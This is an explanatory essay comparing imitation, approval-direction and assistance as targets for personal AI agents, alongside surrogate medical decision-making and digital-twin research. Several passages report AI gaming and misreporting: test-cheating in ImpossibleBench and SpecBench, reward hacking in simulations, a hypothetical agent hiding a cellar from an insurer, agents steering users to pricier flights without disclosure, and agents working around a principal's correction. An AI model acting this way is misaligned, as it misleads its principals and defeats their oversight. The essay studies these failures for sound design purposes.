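# Acting as a person would, or acting in that person's interest: what a personal AI agent should aim at

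## Three things a personal agent could aim at

A personal AI agent is an AI system that makes decisions and acts for one person, called its principal. It may book travel, answer mail, pay bills or renew an insurance contract, usually with access to that person's accounts and messages. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes four such agents that companies now offer or plan: Grok Bot from xAI, Muse from Meta, dots from OpenAI, and Cue, whose agents are meant to have their own email, phone, computer and wallet. These systems continue work over time, but the user still sets the goals and decides when they may take consequential steps.

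*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) starts from the legal definition of agency: one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent consents. The principal's instructions always leave something unspecified. For example, a principal might ask for a document to go by overnight mail without naming a courier. The law fills such gaps with implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need, and with a duty of loyalty, which requires everything the agent does in that role to be for the principal's benefit. The law also penalizes agents who exceed their authority, so a human agent who spends $150 when authorized to spend $100 may owe the other $50. A software agent's instructions have the same gaps, but the software cannot be made to pay for overspending.

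So a designer has to settle beforehand what the agent should try to get right when the instructions stop. That is its target, and the main candidates are the principal's likely action, the principal's approval and the principal's interests. (Relatives who decide for an unconscious patient face a similar choice, between what the patient would have chosen and what is best for the patient.)

### Imitation, approval-direction and assistance

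In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. (Insurance policies, which also appear below, are always labeled with a letter.) A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and the agent tries to make the score as high as possible. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to get a higher score. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

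An agent that aims at imitation tries to do what its principal would do in the same situation. Wu and colleagues want a personal agent to "make decisions as the user would", and they formulate this as an optimisation problem. The policy is adjusted to give the highest possible probability to the user's observed behaviour across a set of situations, while keeping the picture of the user consistent across tasks. The objective does not specify which outcomes are good.

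An approval-directed agent aims to take the action the principal would rate highest after considering it. Whoever does the rating is called the overseer. In the essay *Approval directed agents*, the overseer, Hugh, may hypothetically use powerful computers, hindsight, many assistants and very long periods of time before rating what the agent, Arthur, proposes to do. A designer therefore has to choose how much time, help and information to assume the overseer has.

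An agent that aims at assistance infers what its principal wants or needs and acts to bring it about. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, model this as a two-player game with a shared reward function. Only the human knows the reward function at the start, and the assistant has to infer it from what the human does. They contrast this with code-completion tools, which predict the user's next action when they should complement it, and with training on human ratings, which rewards a bad answer if it fools the rater. Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-direction, groups a narrow form of assistance with the other two targets as "act-based".

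### An invented example: Maya's home insurance

Maya, an invented principal, has renewed the same home insurance in nine of the last ten years. This year her agent has three offers to choose from. A flood without cover would cost her £60,000. If an offer covers floods, its expected cost is its price. If it excludes them, its expected cost is its price plus the chance of a flood times £60,000.

| Offer | Yearly price | Floods | Expected cost at 1% yearly flood risk | Expected cost at 0.1% |
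| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A (renewal) | £620 | excluded | £1,220 | £680 |
| Policy B | £410 | excluded | £1,010 | £470 |
| Policy C | £700 | covered | £700 | £700 |

An imitating agent picks Policy A, though an exact copy of Maya's habits would pick it about nine times in ten. Policy A costs £210 more than Policy B and also excludes floods, so no estimate of the flood risk makes it the cheapest. Maya may renew it because she likes how the insurer handled an old claim, or because she has never looked at another quote. The agent copies her choice in either case because the record of renewals is the same.

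An approval-directed agent's choice depends on how long Maya thinks about the offers. At a glance, she sees two that exclude floods and one that is expensive, and she rates Policy B highest. After an hour with the flood map, she may prefer Policy C. Either rating counts as her approval. If she misreads the map, the agent acts on her mistake.

An assisting agent works from its own estimates. It picks Policy C if it puts the yearly flood risk at 1% and Policy B if it puts the risk at 0.1%. The two policies are equally good when the expected flood loss equals the extra £290 for Policy C, which happens at a risk of £290 / £60,000, or about 0.48%. This assumes Maya cares only about average cost. If losing £60,000 would mean losing her house, and so counts double for her, the threshold drops to about 0.24%. A flood map can't show how much the loss matters to Maya, so the agent has to infer that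 from her or ask her. Laidlaw and colleagues consider such asking a strength of their approach, since an assistant that is unsure of the goal benefits from finding out.

Past behaviour, the principal's understanding and the agent's estimates all have known weaknesses as guides. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), which focuses on one person with one agent, discusses six candidate goals: following instructions, following the intentions behind them, serving the preferences that behaviour reveals, serving the preferences a rational and informed person would have, serving the person's interests, and acting in line with values.

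Its objections to revealed preferences apply directly to imitation. People choose things that harm them out of ignorance or addiction, and people who have had little learn to want little. Behaviour is also poor evidence of what people want in rare situations, such as floods and other emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that aligning an AI system with revealed preferences is not enough, and notes that a person can click on a link without benefiting from it. Assistance has the same problem if it learns from the same behaviour, because many reward functions fit any given behaviour. Maya's renewals, for example, fit loyalty, a wish to save time and inattention equally well.

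An hour with the flood map brings Maya's approval closer to an informed preference by correcting errors of fact. That doesn't help when a person fully understands the facts and still wants something self-destructive. Aiming at the person's interests addresses that case, but the agent may then go against what the person asked for. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which proposes that agents owe their users a duty of care like a trustee's, discusses the worry that such an agent would refuse to recommend a vape to a user who asked for one, because vaping is bad for the user's health. An agent that buys Policy C after Maya has asked for the cheapest cover also puts her interests ahead of her request.

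### Why growing capability matters

Each of these targets will be slightly wrong. The record of Maya's behaviour is incomplete, her ratings contain mistakes, and "lowest expected cost" only approximates what she wants. A weak agent that can only choose among three quotes can't exploit these flaws much. A stronger agent that also fills in the application form might find that leaving out the cellar lowers the premium. Its score would improve, but the insurer would refuse to pay if the cellar flooded. Raising a score in a way its designer did not want is usually called reward hacking.

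*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes experiments that produced the effect on purpose. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulations (traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) with nine flawed reward functions, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks, among other things. The true goal suffered in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the change came suddenly at some threshold. One reward function scored average speed on a highway, although the true goal was short journeys. The smaller networks let a car merge from the on-ramp, and their behaviour gave little warning of what the larger ones would do. The larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the much more numerous cars on the highway moving fast but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

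For language models the evidence is more mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) set programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so that any pass meant cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined them. Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores. But the gap widened with the size of the project. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, and longer search did not reliably close it. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to, because the gap also includes code that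 fails from lack of skill, and better models have more skill.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how evaluations of language models go wrong, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a related model with further reinforcement learning, and warns against inferring a general effect of scale from comparisons between models. A safer claim than "stronger agents cheat more" is that hard training against an imperfect score and more room to act each give an agent more chances to depart from the goal.

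There is also a theoretical argument about the far end of this road. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a very capable agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes, and ask how much the score must say about the designer's true preferences for the result to be safe. Their bound has the form

information needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is a capable agent's highest chance, averaged over the environments it might face, of bringing about any one particular outcome. D is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It compares an acceptable level of performance with roughly what an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary score, and it grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The formula includes the factor 1/p because a safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable,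 so the score has to identify fallbacks. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, one outcome might take terabytes to describe and the list of fallbacks might run to millions or billions.

Under these conditions random or simple behaviour is safe, and the harm comes from competence. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a flawed score can still do some good if something limits the agent's capability enough. The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, since a person who dislikes one flood will dislike the next. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that it would still need a prohibitive amount of information. That argument relies on further simplifications and is less secure than the theorem.

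The result concerns scores for outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues distinguish from the scores for actions that designers use when they train an AI system to imitate people. Assistance carries the risk of outcome scores if the agent ever settles on a guess about the reward function and stops learning. Approval-direction scores actions, but a capable agent can find actions that only look good to the overseer. Imitation is limited by the person being copied, so even a perfect imitator would still renew Policy A. Outcome scores are attractive because they don't have this limit. A designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

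### Four tests of failing safely

Since every target will sometimes miss, it matters what happens when it does. Four tests separate good failures from bad ones:

- Severity: how bad is the harm for an error of a given size?
- Growth: does the harm get worse as the agent becomes more capable?
- Visibility: can the principal see it?
- Correction: can the principal still put it right?

How much Maya loses depends heavily on the circumstances. Suppose the true flood risk is 1% and an assisting agent puts it at 0.1%, a tenfold error. It buys Policy B, which has an expected cost £310 a year higher than Policy C. She is £290 better off than with Policy C in a dry year, but £59,710 worse off in a year with a flood. An imitating agent that makes no error buys Policy A, which has an expected cost £520 a year higher than Policy C, though this leaves her no worse off than she would have been on her own.

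As the agent improves, its mistakes about the flood risk should shrink, but its mistakes about what Maya wants may not. Improvement can also make a new error possible, because only an agent capable enough to find the trick with the cellar can use it.

Maya can catch the wasted £210 by comparing two quotes. The flood estimate is harder to catch, because she sees it only if the agent shows it. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents on simulated users who made identical requests. When the users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthy ones and $128 to the poor ones. Across the models tested, agents rarely disclosed such a trade-off. In most cases they presented the more expensive flight without mentioning that a cheaper one existed, so a user who read only the recommendation would have no reason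 to object.

To make correction possible, Wu and colleagues want users to be able to revoke a delegation at any time, and they want agents to save checkpoints, undo steps and verify irreversible actions before taking them. Laidlaw and colleagues show correction working in the building game Minecraft. Their assistant builds the walls of a house too high, the human breaks one block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. This human is watching and can easily break a block. Maya can change insurer at the next renewal if she has noticed the problem by then, but changing after the flood would be too late.

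Deference means leaving a decision to the principal or accepting the principal's correction. An agent that pursues Maya's interests and is confident it knows them better than she does may treat her correction as another mistake to work around.

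## Deciding for patients who cannot decide

Hospitals have faced a human version of this choice for decades. When a patient is unconscious, or has dementia too advanced to follow an explanation, a surrogate has to accept or refuse a ventilator, a feeding tube or an operation. The surrogate is usually a spouse, a child or another close relative. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) cites a study in which 47% of hospital patients over 65 needed a surrogate within 48 hours of admission. In intensive care, more than 70% of deaths follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves, according to *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019).

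### Three standards in a fixed order

American practice gives surrogates three standards and an order in which to try them:

1. Known wishes: follow the patient's own instructions, for example in an advance directive, a document that people write while they can still decide.
2. Substituted judgment: if there are no instructions that settle the matter, choose as the patient would have chosen.
3. Best interests: if nobody can tell what the patient would have chosen, choose what is best for the patient.

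*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* points out that most of the controversy concerns substituted judgment, because most patients have no advance directive. Substituted judgment is close to imitation, and the best-interests standard is close to assistance. Approval-direction has no direct counterpart, because the patient can't rate anything.

Substituted judgment began as a rule about money. Early nineteenth-century English courts could spend an incompetent adult's property only for that person's own benefit. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1815), this restriction stopped them from helping close relatives in need, even though the owner would clearly have wanted to help. The courts avoided the restriction by asking how the owner would have used the money.

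American judges took up the idea in the 1970s, when ventilators could keep people alive who would never wake. In *In re Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court let the family of a young woman in a persistent vegetative state decide about her ventilator as they believed she would have. A year later, in the *Saikewicz* case, a Massachusetts court asked what a 67-year-old man with leukaemia would choose if he were competent, although a profound intellectual disability had always kept him from making such a choice. Phillips and Wendler note that the courts disagreed about what the standard meant, and that a New York court in 1980 described it in terms of best interests. The *Saikewicz* wording eventually became the usual one.

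The main argument for substituted judgment is autonomy. A competent adult may refuse treatment, and doctors respect the refusal because the decision belongs to the patient. Phillips and Wendler describe a patient with Alzheimer's disease who is about to lose the ability to decide. It would be strange for doctors to defer to her values until then and ignore them afterward. A more practical argument is that a surrogate often can't work out a patient's interests without knowing the patient's values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, observe that often no single treatment is medically best, because the answer depends on how the patient would trade a longer life against a better one.

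US law treats the surrogate as an agent whose authority is limited like any other agent's. *Surrogate Selection* (Pope, 2010) retells the case of a 56-year-old homeless man with a brain haemorrhage and an 80 to 90% chance of remaining in a vegetative state. The law gave the decision to his son, although the man had been out of contact with his family for several years. The son called him a fighter and wanted full treatment, including surgery. A counsellor at a homeless shelter, who had talked with the man at least every couple of weeks, reported that he wanted to stay out of hospitals and have no aggressive care at the end of his life. In Pope's account, a surrogate who departs from the patient's instructions, preferences and best interests exceeds her authority, and a court can replace her. But doctors usually comply with a surrogate who demands treatment, even when they think the treatment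 is wrong.

### English law and the UN disability convention

English judges invented substituted judgment, but the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, requires anyone who decides for an adult without capacity to act in that person's best interests. The decider must consider, among other things, the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially any written statement from when they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced them. A valid advance decision to refuse a treatment binds doctors outright. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the purpose of the best-interests test is to look at the matter from the patient's point of view, though it added that the patient's wishes need not always prevail.

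So the two systems are closer than their labels suggest. They differ when there is good evidence that the patient would have made a choice that looks bad for them. An American surrogate should still make that choice, while an English decider must take the evidence seriously but may reject that choice.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which Britain has ratified, requires safeguards that respect a person's "rights, will and preferences" and does not mention best interests. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states should stop using best-interests tests for adults. If nobody can establish what a person wants even after serious effort, the committee says deciders should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. It also wants supported decision-making to replace surrogates. *It changes your mind*,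 an article on dementia, explains that with this support the person still decides, and that the same person may need a surrogate for complex finances but not for planning an afternoon.

Critics of the committee's view answer that support can't help someone in a coma, and that a person's present will can conflict with their lasting preferences. Someone in a manic episode may want to give away savings they have guarded for thirty years. In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took a middle position, proposing that decision-makers give particular weight to a person's wishes and feelings. Parliament left that proposal out when it amended the Act in 2019.

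### How often surrogates predict correctly

Researchers cannot ask a comatose patient whether the surrogate's answer is right. Instead, they describe a hypothetical illness to a competent patient, ask which treatments the patient would want, and separately ask the surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a ventilator. After a few months, recovery is unlikely, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stops.

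*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pooled 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds, from the same review, that the 95% confidence interval was 63% to 72%, and that accuracy was 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health but only 58% for scenarios about dementia. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so surrogates did poorly on dementia, one of the main conditions for which patients need them.

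Two popular remedies did not measurably improve surrogates' predictions. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than relatives the law assigned, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand did no better than those who had not. The discussions were one-off, informal conversations, so longer and better-guided ones might still help.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared how accurately patients' treatment choices were predicted by surrogates and by a simple rule that used no information about the individual. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. Many scenarios gave no numbers, so the researchers went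 by whether the wording about recovery was positive or negative. On the scenarios that the rule could handle, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates, who knew the patients, were right 78.4% of the time.

But the rule's mistakes all affect people with unusual wishes. In a US survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that always predicts refusal would be wrong for all the others.

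### Whose wishes surrogates follow

The 68% accuracy figure counts giving an unwanted resuscitation and withholding a wanted one as the same mistake, so it doesn't show which mistake surrogates make more often. Batteux and colleagues separated what people predict from what they choose. They recruited 153 people in Britain who were in romantic relationships and gave them two scenarios in which a burdensome treatment would either restore the patient's health or leave the patient badly impaired (bedbound in one scenario, unaware in the other). The chance of success fell in steps from 90% to 10%, and participants marked the point at which they would stop accepting the treatment. They chose for themselves, chose for their partner, and predicted what their partner would choose.

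Participants' predictions of what their partner would choose hardly differed from what they chose for themselves. But they accepted treatment for their partner at a chance of success almost 7 percentage points lower than for themselves, and almost 5 points lower than they expected their partner to accept. People seem to use their own wishes as a guide to their partner's and, separately, to protect their partner more than that guide suggests. The predictions may have been right, since couples tend to have things in common, but the partners took no part, so this could not be checked. Participants who had talked about the subject felt that they knew their partner's wishes better, and those who felt this were more confident in their decisions. Neither the talking nor the confidence brought their choices closer to their predictions.

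*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* helps to explain this. Its participants believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put aside their own.

The lean towards treatment reverses when the patient has dementia. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* (2024), Nicholas, Langa and colleagues asked survey respondents what a surrogate should do for various patients. According to NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*, 92% would follow an advance directive asking for life-extending care if the patient had only physical impairments, but 68% would if the patient had only dementia. When the directive asked for comfort care, 89% would follow it for a patient with dementia and 77% for a patient without. So some respondents would override written instructions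 in either direction, and how many would do so depended on the patient's condition.

*Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger experiment from October 2026 with nearly 6,000 respondents. They endorsed life-sustaining treatment for 21.5% of patients with dementia and 39.8% of those without, and people who wanted such treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it. The descriptions did not give the patient's chance of survival or the severity of the dementia, so different guesses about prognosis may explain some of the gap. Respondents were also judging strangers, which is easier than deciding for a relative.

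Surrogates sometimes seem to predict a patient's choices badly because they aren't trying to predict them. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences, although US physicians largely think preferences should come first. It also cites a review in which relatives predicted more accurately when researchers told them to use substituted judgment.

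### Objections to substituted judgment

Critics argue from these findings that the standard is impracticable. Most patients never faced anything like their present situation while they were competent, and a frightened relative will probably do worse than a volunteer answering a questionnaire. Earp and colleagues reply that the uncertainty comes from the patient's incapacity, so changing the standard won't remove it. If nobody knows how the patient weighed pain against time, a surrogate who aims at best interests lacks the same information. This seems right for close decisions, but it is less convincing where one treatment is clearly better medically, because judging best interests then requires much less information about the patient.

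A deeper objection is that there may be no fact about what the patient would decide, and so nothing to predict. *A Mixed Judgment Standard* describes an argument by Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), who ask under what conditions we should imagine the patient deciding. We could imagine her on the last day she had capacity, when her judgment was at its best, in her typical state of mind, or in some ideal state she never reached. These can give different answers, and the substituted judgment standard doesn't specify which to use. The designer of an approval-directed agent has to make the same kind of choice when setting how long the overseer thinks and with what help.

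The paper illustrates this with Phil, a retired philosopher who lived for his research and his family and became anxious and indecisive late in life. After a stroke, he is permanently unconscious and on a respirator. The younger Phil would probably have had it removed, and the older Phil would probably have been too frightened to make that decision. The paper proposes that his daughter ask what she would decide if she had her father's values. She would then use her own way of making decisions and wouldn't have to choose between the younger Phil's and the older Phil's. But she would still have to keep her own values out, and the studies of couples suggest that people find this hard.

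Other critics deny that the standard has anything to do with autonomy. Doctors respect a competent patient's actual decisions, and nobody thinks they should act on decisions that patient would have made but never did. So it is unclear why a hypothetical decision should gain authority when the patient falls unconscious. Phillips and Wendler accept much of this and propose a different reading, the "endorsed life" approach, in which the surrogate picks the option that best promotes the kind of life the patient actually valued. What the patient would have chosen is then good but not conclusive evidence about that life.

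Their examples show how the two readings differ. Suppose a patient regularly misjudged probabilities. A surrogate who copied him faithfully would misjudge them too, and it is hard to see how that respects him. Or suppose he avoided needles all his life and now needs intravenous antibiotics. Whether the surrogate should refuse them depends on why he avoided needles, and in particular on whether he valued living without them. Maya's insurance renewals raise the same problem, since they could express loyalty or inattention. The endorsed-life approach handles this problem better than plain imitation, but it requires the surrogate to judge which of the patient's habits express values and which are mistakes, and the surrogate's own wishes can easily affect that judgment.

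Interests can also change after a person loses capacity. A woman who always said she would rather die than live with dementia might develop it, enjoy her days and then catch pneumonia. Her earlier values favour letting her die, but her present contentment favours antibiotics. Even people who keep their capacity change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients made unpredictable changes to their preferences about end-of-life care. *A Mixed Judgment Standard* replies that values are more stable than preferences, but it concedes that dementia is a hard case. Phillips and Wendler limit their argument to patients who can't express a view or don't object. Neither reply settles whether to treat the woman's pneumonia.

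Finally, many patients care more about who decides than about what that person decides. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* finds that over half of the patients in the studies it reviews preferred to have a surrogate decide, and that this was especially common in Asian populations. *Admission to intensive care*, a review about very old patients, reports that most want their family involved and trust them highly, even though families are poor at predicting what patients want. A defender of substituted judgment can say that handing the decision to a daughter is itself a choice, and that respecting it means letting her decide. That is a good reply, but it also means that success is no longer measured by how accurately she predicts what the patient would have chosen.

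### Predicting the choice by computer

If a one-sentence rule can predict a patient's wishes as well as a spouse can, a better statistical model might predict them more accurately than a spouse. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the design. A large survey would record people's age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, along with the treatments they would want in various scenarios. When a patient loses capacity, the model would compare the patient's characteristics with the survey data and estimate the probability that they would want a given treatment.

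*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working version built with machine learning. Its developers used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, one on data a hospital would probably have, and one on more detailed information about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%. This isn't directly comparable with the 68% for surrogates, which covers many other questions, but all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

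Earp and colleagues want to go further and fine-tune a language model (give it additional training) on the patient's own emails, posts, interviews and health records. They call the resulting model a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. They have not yet tested a complete prototype, but they are somewhat encouraged by language models that imitate healthy survey respondents.

There is also some evidence from general-purpose models. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 choices between cancer treatments, and it predicted 20 more with about 70% accuracy. In a second study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), GPT-4 predicted choices between donor kidneys with 75.5% accuracy from one earlier answer and 80.0% from five. Both studies used synthetic patients, whose answers the researchers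 generated from statistical models of real patients' choices. These answers are probably more regular than those of real people. In the kidney study, GPT-4 also reached most of its accuracy after a single answer, so much of that accuracy may reflect what patients have in common.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the personalised version faces a dilemma. If the patient's messages contain a clear statement about the treatment, the family can read it, with the date and context that fine-tuning removes. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population and presents the result in something like the patient's voice. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word.

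Earp and colleagues think that a P4 could also give reasons, for example by citing an email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive like the recipient's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. But a fine-tuned model can produce a plausible reason whether or not its prediction depends on it, so somebody would have to look up the email anyway. The search tool seems better for a patient who once said something decisive. However, the dilemma leaves out the most common kind of evidence, which is many small remarks and choices that each have little bearing on the treatment. In both Cheng studies, GPT-4 became more accurate as it received more answers to related questions, though none of those answers settled the new question. A predictor could be useful for combining such evidence.

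*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (that the surrogate ought to do the same). Better data can only help with the factual question. Even a very accurate prediction is not consent, because consent is an act that gives a doctor permission, and a prediction is only evidence about a decision that nobody made. This objection applies just as much to a husband's prediction, so it is no reason to prefer relatives as predictors. Relatives have another claim, though, if the patient chose or trusted them to decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how to make the decision. The other five would not use one because they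 based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

Hospitals have not adopted any of these systems. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) attribute this to developers mistakenly designing predictors as substitute advance directives that give a few general answers, when an intensive-care team needs help with particular decisions over hours and days. Better design also cannot make every prediction checkable. Earp and colleagues point out that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who dies or never regains capacity, and that the illness may have changed a patient who does recover.

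### A principal who can be asked

The main reason surrogates use substituted judgment is that the patient can't consent. That reason doesn't apply to Maya, who can answer a message. When her agent predicts her choice of insurance without asking, it does so to save her time, and it needs her permission to do that. She can give permission in advance, for example by telling it to renew anything under £50 without asking. The agent's authority then comes from a decision she actually made rather than a hypothetical one.

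Unlike a comatose patient, Maya can also check the agent's predictions. The agent could predict her answers to fifty questions, then ask her the questions and count its mistakes. The surrogate studies are a good reason to do this before trusting it. In those studies, couples who had talked about treatment felt surer of their partner's wishes but didn't follow them more faithfully, and an agent that has read ten years of Maya's mail may sound just as sure. One reason surrogates choose too much treatment is that they don't want to lose a spouse, and the agent doesn't have that motive. But it could also misjudge her wishes if it falls back on the most common views in its training data, a worry that critics of the P4 have raised. Its mistakes would then mostly affect principals with unusual wishes, as with the coma rule.

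The case for putting interests above wishes is weaker for Maya than for a patient. Under the Mental Capacity Act, no one may treat a person as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise, or before giving them all practicable help to decide. By analogy, an agent that thinks Maya is wrong to exclude floods should show her the flood map and then buy what she asks for.

Still, Maya will sometimes be asleep, on a plane or tired of questions, and the agent will then have to guess as a surrogate does. When emergency doctors don't know what an unconscious patient wants, they usually start life support, because they can withdraw it if they learn the patient didn't want it, but they can't undo a death. Similarly, an agent that can't reach Maya before her cover lapses could buy a policy that she can cancel within two weeks.

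## Language models built to answer as a particular person

Healthy people, unlike comatose patients, can answer the same questions as the language models built to imitate them, and researchers have compared the two sets of answers for thousands of people. The results show how closely current systems imitate particular people, but not whether a perfect copy would be a safe agent.

Researchers often call a language model built to answer as a particular person a digital twin. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a twin's task is to answer new questions as that person would, based on the person's real responses. Most twins need no special training. A researcher puts the person's interview or survey answers into the prompt (the text the model reads before responding), then tells the model to answer a new question as that person. The underlying model is the same for everyone, so all the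 twins share its habits. The alternative is to fine-tune the model on people's answers, as the proposed P4 would do for patients.

### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built copies of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, following a script written by sociologists and adding its own follow-up questions. The script ran from the person's life story to their views on policing. The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, twice, two weeks apart. Each copy then answered the same questions with that person's full interview transcript in its prompt.

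The copies picked the participant's answer 68.85% of the time. Guessing would have been right 27% of the time, because the questions had 3.7 options on average. (Hospital surrogates were right 68% of the time, but on different questions, so the two figures aren't comparable.) The participants themselves repeated only 81.25% of their answers after two weeks. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second:

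68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

The often-quoted 85% is a ratio of 0.85, where 1 would mean that the copy predicts a person's answers as well as the person repeats them. The copy gets 69% of answers right, though the 85% is easily misread as that share. The ratio should be compared with 0.71 rather than zero, since copies that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology already reached 0.71.

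Park and colleagues have since revised and retitled the paper and rerun the copies on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy was 60.4% with demographics alone, 69.4% with the interview, and 72.8% with the interview plus the participant's other survey answers. The participants' own consistency was 79.5%, so the most accurate copies closed about two thirds of the gap between demographics and that figure. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy was still 67.1%, so much less than two hours of interview would have done nearly as well.

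Some of this accuracy comes from looking up answers in the interviews, where participants state the answer to about one survey question in ten. The interviews also give the model a basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model has to rely almost entirely on general information about people.

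The copies did much worse at predicting what people do with money. Participants played five economic games for real stakes, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview copies missed a participant's choice by 0.28 on average, the same as predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Adding survey answers didn't help the copies. This discouraging result is at least as relevant to a personal agent as the survey result, because the agent has to take actions with consequences.

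Park and two co-authors founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and another co-author holds equity in it. The team collected the data and ran the first analyses before Simile was founded, and revised the paper afterwards.

### The Columbia mega-study

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team led from Columbia University, set a harder test. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered over 500 questions on their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. They invited these people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 did. They pre-registered all 19 studies, recording beforehand their plan and the 164 outcomes they would measure. For each participant, they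 then gave GPT-4.1 the full set of earlier answers and asked it the new questions.

They measured accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the copy's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale of 1 to 7, a copy that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one step out of six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the copies' answers and the people's.

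| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 scored by a model given no information about the person. The difference between giving the model 500 of the person's answers and giving it 14 demographic facts was small enough to be chance. The correlation improved more, but 0.20 is still low. Squared, it corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people.

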